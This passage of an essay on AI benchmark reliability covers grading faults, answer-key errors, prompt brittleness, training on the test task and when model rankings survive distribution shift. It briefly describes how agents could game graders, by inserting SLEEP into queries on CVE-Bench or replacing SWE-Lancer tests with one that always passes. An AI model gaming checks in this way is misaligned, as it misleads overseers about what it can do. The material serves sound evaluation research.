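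Like a partial-input baseline, the do-nothing agent's score shows how much credit an agent can get without the tested ability, but not whether the GPT-4o agent got its points that way. To find out, researchers would have to score the possible and impossible requests separately and check whether the agent looked up the ticket rules before refusing.

Other faults came from checks that were too narrow. KernelBench tests how well models write programs for graphics processors by comparing each program's output with that of a reference program. The test inputs contain different random numbers but always have the same shape and memory layout, so a program that works only for that shape can pass. Zhu and colleagues re-examined a published set of these programs and found that the benchmark had overstated the share of correct ones by about 31 percentage points.

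A grading program can also rely on a surface pattern. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can attack websites. In one kind of attack, the attacker tells the database to pause if a guess about its contents is right, and learns the answer from the delay. The benchmark recorded a success whenever the pause command, SLEEP, appeared in the database's log, even if the database had never run it. Agents could pass by putting SLEEP anywhere in a query, which raised measured performance by 32.5 points.

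In SWE-Lancer, a coding benchmark, a password stops the agent from reading the file that contains the tests, but the agent can still replace them with a test that always passes and score 100%. This shows that the exploit is possible, but it isn't evidence that the agents with published scores used it.

Faults can also lower scores. OSWorld includes tasks on live websites, and by the time of the review, 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome browser section had stopped working because the sites had changed. This made one leading agent's score in that section 28 points too low. An agent tested later could therefore score lower than one tested earlier without being less capable.

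### Wrong answers in the key

Developers who follow the agent checklist also verify the reference answers. BetterBench asks developers to document how they labelled the data and controlled its quality, but its reviewers did not check the answers themselves, and a thoroughly documented benchmark can still mark correct answers wrong.

This can happen even when the questions are hard and experts write them. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a corrected version of its advanced mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems. If every error had made the stored answer wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 58% on the old version. The real limit was probably higher, since an error in a problem doesn't always change its answer. Answers marked wrong on the old version could still have been correct, and running the model again would not have revealed which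 ones were.

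## Whether model rankings survive when scores fall

Mistakes in an answer key can make every model's score too low while leaving the models in the right order. Harder questions and stricter grading can do the same. Someone who only wants to know which of two models is better may therefore not mind that both scores are wrong.

### Hardt's defence of benchmarks

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt bases a defence of benchmarks on this point in his book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) and in an essay of the same title for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. He accepts the usual criticisms, including that researchers overfit to test sets and that results often fail to transfer to the real world. Statisticians would have restricted access to the test sets, but machine-learning researchers published them online and competed on them for years. Hardt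 calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" because they should have failed, yet the field advanced by using them.

Hardt argues that model rankings replicate even when scores don't, and concludes that rankings are the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks. Models that do better on CIFAR-10 mostly do better on ImageNet, and models that do better on ImageNet tend to do better on other datasets. The order of the classifiers also hardly changed on the new ImageNet photographs. To test a larger shift, researchers built ImageNot, a collection of noisy web data that matches ImageNet in size but otherwise differs from it as much as possible. They trained the main network designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, and the ranking was the same. This is evidence that ImageNet identified good designs, but it doesn't show that a network already trained on ImageNet would keep its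 rank on very different images.

Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) sums up his view of benchmarks as "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable". His essay describes three problems that came with language models:

- Outsiders don't know what a model trained on, so a weaker model can outrank a stronger one because it had better preparation for the test.
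- Leaderboards combine many tasks into one ranking, and the order at the top can then depend on which weak models are on the list.
- Once models are as good as the people who grade them, researchers run out of ways to test them. Models that act as judges favour their own answers. Researchers can correct this bias with a few human labels, but for the newest models even the best correction is worth no more than doubling the number of labels.

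When a leaderboard orders models by average rank, adding a model can reverse the order of two others whose answers haven't changed. Suppose model A beats model B on three of five tasks and loses on the other two, so A's average rank is 1.4 and B's is 1.6. Then someone adds model C, which comes last on the three tasks A wins and places between B and A on the other two. A's average rank becomes 1.8 and B's stays at 1.6, so B now leads.

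### Accuracy on a line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (*Accuracy on the Line*, 2021) tested how widely the pattern in the ImageNet replication holds. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and compared their accuracy on familiar and shifted data. The models often fell close to a straight line when accuracies were plotted on the probit scale, where Recht and colleagues had also found better fits. The closeness of the fit is measured by R², the share of the variation in accuracy on the shifted data that the line accounts for.

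| Familiar data | Shifted data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A second collection of similar images | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, scored on the worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs from automatic cameras | Cameras in new places | 0.881 for models pretrained on ImageNet, 0.536 for the rest |
| CIFAR-10 | The same images with random noise added | 0.44 |

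Training for longer, adding more of the same data or changing the training settings moved a model along the line but not off it.

Such a line predicts a new model's accuracy on the new images from its accuracy on the old ones. Among the CIFAR-10 models that Recht and colleagues tested, the random-features model scored 85.6% on the old images and 73.1% on the new ones, and the Wide ResNet scored 95.9% and 89.7%. On the probit scale, their old accuracies are 1.06 and 1.74 and their new ones are 0.62 and 1.26, so the line through them has a slope of about 0.95. PyramidNet's old accuracy of 98.4% is 2.14 on this scale, so the line predicts a new accuracy of 1.26 + 0.95 × (2.14 − 1.74) = 1.64, or about 95%. Its actual accuracy was 95.5%.

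People who have tested a few older models on the new data can therefore estimate a new model's accuracy as well as its rank. If nobody has tested any model there, they don't know where the line lies and can at best use the old scores to rank models. Even a very good fit doesn't determine the order of models with similar scores. PNASNet, for example, fell from first place to third on ImageNetV2.

Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory of why such different models share a line. In it, two classes form round clouds of points in a space with d dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their spread σ by γ, then pushes them a distance β in a random direction. For a linear classifier trained only on the old data, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

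|Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) − (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy)| ≤ (β/γσ) · √(2 ln(2/δ)/d)

The left side is the classifier's distance from a line with slope α/γ. If β/γσ is 0.5 and δ is 0.05, this distance is at most 0.14 with 100 dimensions and 0.004 with 100,000. The bound shrinks because, in many dimensions, a random push is almost at right angles to whatever direction the classifier uses. The theory assumes the push is random, and if an adversary who knows the models chooses its direction, the new accuracies can be far from a line.

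Pretraining on other data may also move a model off the line, since that data can contain information about the shift. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on CIFAR-10 stayed on the CIFAR-10 line, but pretrained networks followed a different line on the wildlife photographs.

For models tested on tissue slides from breast cancer patients, there was no linear relation between accuracy at familiar hospitals and accuracy at a new one. Among models with 95% accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread, so the scores from familiar hospitals would have given a hospital almost no help in choosing among these models.

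### When higher scores go with worse results

A shift can also reverse model rankings. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with many irrelevant features can make accuracy before and after a shift negatively correlated, so that models with higher scores on the old data tend to do worse on the new data. Shortcuts can have the same effect. For linear classifiers, the researchers prove a lower bound on the error after the shift under certain conditions.

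The formula for the score of a system that relies on a cue shows when an order reverses. With w for the reliance on the cue, c for the cue's accuracy and a for the system's accuracy without it, the score can be written as

a + w · (c − a)

Suppose that two models have the same skill (a = 80%) and differ only in how much they rely on the cue:

| Reliance on the cue (w) | Cue right on 90% of items | Cue right on 50% | Cue right on 10% |
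|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 82% | 74% | 66% |
| 0.6 | 86% | 62% | 38% |

Whether a ranking survives depends on why the models' scores differed. If two models are equally skilled but one relies more on the cue, that model leads as long as the cue is more accurate than the models are without it. It falls behind once the cue is less accurate than that, even if the cue is still right more than half the time. If the models differ only in skill, their order stays the same however accurate the cue is.

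Zech and colleagues trained pneumonia networks with different disease rates at two hospitals. The networks' ranking at those hospitals reversed completely in Indiana. Indiana had so few pneumonia cases that a complete reversal may be partly luck, but the networks did differ in how much they gained from recognising the hospital, as the formula requires for a reversal.

### Typing errors, quotation marks and rankings

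Language models add a difficulty that image classifiers didn't have, because their answers can change with the wording and layout of the prompt. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, measured what this does to scores and rankings. They made 15 kinds of change to six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU and GPQA, and divided them into four groups:

- Word-level changes add typing errors or extra spaces, drop small words, or split and merge words.
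- Padding puts quotation marks, spaces or blank lines before and after the text.
- Augmentation adds a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanation.
- Paraphrasing has GPT-4o reword the question.

A change counted as preserving meaning if the question still had the same correct answer and kept the information needed to find it. A language model checked 2,400 questions with the riskiest word-level changes and found five that did not meet this condition. Three human experts checked a smaller sample, and their judgments matched the model's 94% of the time.

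The table shows six of the eight models. It lists the fall in score under the most harmful change in each group, in percentage points averaged over the six benchmarks.

| Model | Original score | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
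| Qwen3-8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Some of these losses probably come from answers that the grading program couldn't read, since it accepted only an option placed between two markers. When the prompts included worked examples, quotation marks lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score from 33.1% to 10.7%. Guessing would score 20% to 25% on these questions, which have four or five options, so the model was probably failing to answer in the required form. On HumanEval, a coding benchmark, models copied the prompt's broken words into their programs, which then didn't run. Word-level changes lowered Qwen3-32B's score there from 37.2% to 0.9%.

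To compare rankings, Romanou and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation, which an example with five models can explain:

| Model | Original score | Rank | Score after the change | Rank | Difference in rank (d) | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1 | 79% | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 88% | 2 | 84% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 85% | 3 | 80% | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 80% | 4 | 74% | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 70% | 5 | 62% | 5 | 0 | 0 |

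With n models and no ties, the correlation is

1 − 6 · (sum of d²) / (n · (n² − 1))

Here the rank correlation is 1 − 6 × 6/120 = 0.7. Identical orders give 1, and a complete reversal, like that of the pneumonia networks, gives −1. The correlation would be 0.9 if only D and E had changed places, or if only A and B had, but the second swap matters much more to someone who wants the best model. A high rank correlation therefore doesn't guarantee that the top model stays the same.

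A single change altered the order of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. The average rank correlation with the original order was lowest for blank lines (0.63) and highest for spaces around punctuation (0.91). When the prompts included worked examples, the correlations ranged from 0.74 to 0.97. With six models, swapping two neighbours gives a correlation of 0.94, and moving the leader to fourth place gives 0.66. The researchers ran each test once, so some of the swaps may be due to chance.

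The 63% makes rankings look more fragile than they are, because it counts any swap on any one benchmark. Rankings based on the paper's averages over the six benchmarks are steadier. Without worked examples, 9 of the 15 changes left the order of the six averages unchanged, and each of the other six swapped only two adjacent models. All three Qwen models stayed ahead of all three Llama models throughout. Claude Opus 4.5 began 4.7 points ahead of GPT-5 and stayed ahead under every change.

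Even larger leads can reverse on a single benchmark. On GSM8K, Qwen3-32B scored 65.1% and Llama 3.3 70B scored 53.8%. With padding, Qwen fell to 20.5%, while Llama fell only to 49.2%.

Romanou and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation in a model's right and wrong answers comes from the form of the prompt. They split the variance into a part between questions and a part within the same question:

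total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

If a model always solves half of the questions and solves each of the others in half of its versions, its accuracy is 75% and the total variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The variance between versions of the same question is 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125, or two thirds of the total. This share was about half for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial models. For the changes tested, these shares are upper limits on sensitivity to the prompt, because they also include chance differences between runs. Harsher changes would raise the shares.

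Step-by-step reasoning helped Claude Opus 4.5 only slightly. It reduced the average fall from three word-level changes from 2.8 points to 2.4.

How a question is negated can matter even more than its layout. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) asked 29 models whether conclusions containing words like "probably" and "might" follow from a statement. Accuracy differed by up to 64 points between logically equivalent questions, such as whether a conclusion is "incorrect" and whether it is "not correct". Some of this gap may come from a reasonable reading of English, since a question that begins "Is it not correct that" often invites a "yes".

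Most of the models also favoured either "yes" or "no" whatever the question, so their ranking depends on the share of questions whose answer is "yes". Suppose one model is right on 95% of the "yes" questions and 40% of the "no" questions, while a second is right on 50% and 90% respectively. If 70% of the answers are "yes", the first model wins by 78.5% to 62%. If 30% are, the second wins by 78% to 56.5%. Hasan and colleagues therefore score each model by the lower of its two accuracies, and only 9 of the 29 did better than chance on this measure.

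### Training on the test task

Models can also differ in how well their training prepared them for a type of question. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) distinguish this from contamination, because no test question has to leak. A developer trains on the test task by including thousands of other multiple-choice questions in the training data, or by picking the data mixture that gives the best benchmark scores. The researchers consider this legitimate, or at least unavoidable, but it complicates comparisons between models.

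They compared 56 base models, which are language models before their developers train them to follow instructions. To allow for differences in size and training, they fitted the equation

accuracy = α · max(0, log C − c) + θ · N + r

where C is the amount of computation used in training, c is the point below which models only guess, and r is the accuracy of guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computation. They then gave every model the same extra training, on about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests or 600,000 maths problems, and measured the lead again.

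| Benchmark | Newer models' lead | Lead after the same preparation |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7 points | Not significant |
| GSM8K | 19 points | Not significant |
| ARC (science questions), as multiple choice | 12 points | Not significant |
| HellaSwag, as multiple choice | 11 points | Not significant |

The results for ARC and HellaSwag are good evidence that leaked questions were not the main cause of the newer models' lead. Researchers usually give a model these questions without listing the options, then count the option to which it assigns the highest probability as a continuation as its answer. The newer models had no significant lead in this format. They led only when the researchers listed the options and asked the model to choose one, so they seem to have been better at multiple choice rather than at remembering these particular questions.

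The team also created such a lead themselves by training copies of the older models on the same kinds of question. The copies beat the originals by about 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K. The difference disappeared after both groups received further training.

Equal preparation also changed the comparison between model families. Before it, Qwen 1.5 looked far better than Llama 2, and Pythia's models did no better than guessing. After it, models from all three families did about equally well for the computation used to train them, though larger models within a family still beat smaller ones. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare this preparation to altitude training, which gave runners an advantage at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organisers did not try to ban altitude training afterwards, and athletes everywhere took it up.

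The adjusted ranking shows which model has the most potential after training for a task, so it suits a company that plans to train the model further. It is less useful to someone who will use the model as it comes, because that person benefits from whatever preparation the model already has. The method also requires access to the models' weights, which most companies don't release for their best models. The results cover only models from 2024 or earlier with up to 70 billion parameters.

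Benchmarks of similar skills often rank the same models differently. *Train-Before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) extends the method to this problem and finds that the rankings agree better when every model gets the same training for each benchmark before the test.

### Decisions that need a ranking and decisions that need a level

A company choosing between two equally priced coding assistants needs only their ranking, so it doesn't matter if both published scores are 10 points too high. The ranking is most reliable when the gap is large, both models ran in the same harness, and the benchmark resembles the company's own work. It is less reliable when one model may have been trained more on that type of question, or may rely more on a cue that the company's work lacks.

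If one assistant costs twice as much as the other, the company also needs to know how far apart their scores are, because a distribution shift can shrink a 10-point lead to two points without changing the ranking.

Whether a system is safe enough depends on its actual error rate, not its rank. Suppose a clinic will accept a screening system only if it misses at most 5% of cases. One system misses 3% on the benchmark and 8% in the clinic, and another misses 4% on the benchmark and 10% in the clinic. The benchmark ranked them correctly, but the clinic should reject both.

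The same holds for a developer who plans to add safeguards once a model can carry out serious cyberattacks. A score that is too low is the dangerous mistake here, so unreadable answers, overly strict tests and a weak harness matter more than they do in a comparison. Changing the harness moved GPT-6 Astra's score on the ARC-AGI games by as much as 80 points. If those games had tested a dangerous skill, whether the model crossed the developer's limit could have depended on the harness. Extra training on the task before the test is useful here too, because it shows what the model could do for someone willing to prepare it.

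A clinic or developer can measure a system's level of performance directly by testing it on cases from the setting where people will use it. If the system makes no serious errors in n independent cases, its true rate of serious errors is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Three hundred cases without a serious error rule out a rate above about 1%, but ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases. This bound applies only while later cases come from the same distribution, so a hospital that replaces its scanners has to test the system again.
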